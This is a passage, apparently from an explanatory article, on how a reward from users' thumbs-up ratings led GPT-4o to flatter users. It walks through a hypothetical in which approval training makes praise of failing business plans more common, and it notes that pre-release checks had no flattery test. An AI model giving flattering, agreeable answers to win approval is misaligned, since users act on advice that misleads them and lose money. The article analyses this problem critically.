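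One cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI concluded that users sometimes prefer more agreeable answers, and that the new reward had weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check.

Suppose 70% of users approve when a model praises their business plan and 60% approve when it points out a serious flaw. Training on approval will then make praise more common, even if every one of those plans later fails. The users lose money, but the model's score does not reflect their losses because they gave their approval months earlier.

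OpenAI's checks before the release had the same gap. The update did well on standard tests, and people who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update. Users were choosing the answers they liked, and neither they nor a rival seller was trying to exploit anyone, unlike a customer haggling for a tungsten cube.

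Businesses may choose models differently. A company that uses a model to buy supplies can compare the prices it pays with those it paid before, and switch to another model if they rise. People who ask a model for personal advice often have nothing to compare it with. Users exposed GPT-4o's flattery quickly by posting extreme examples online, where other people could see how bad the answers were. A more mildly flattering version might have kept its high ratings for much longer.
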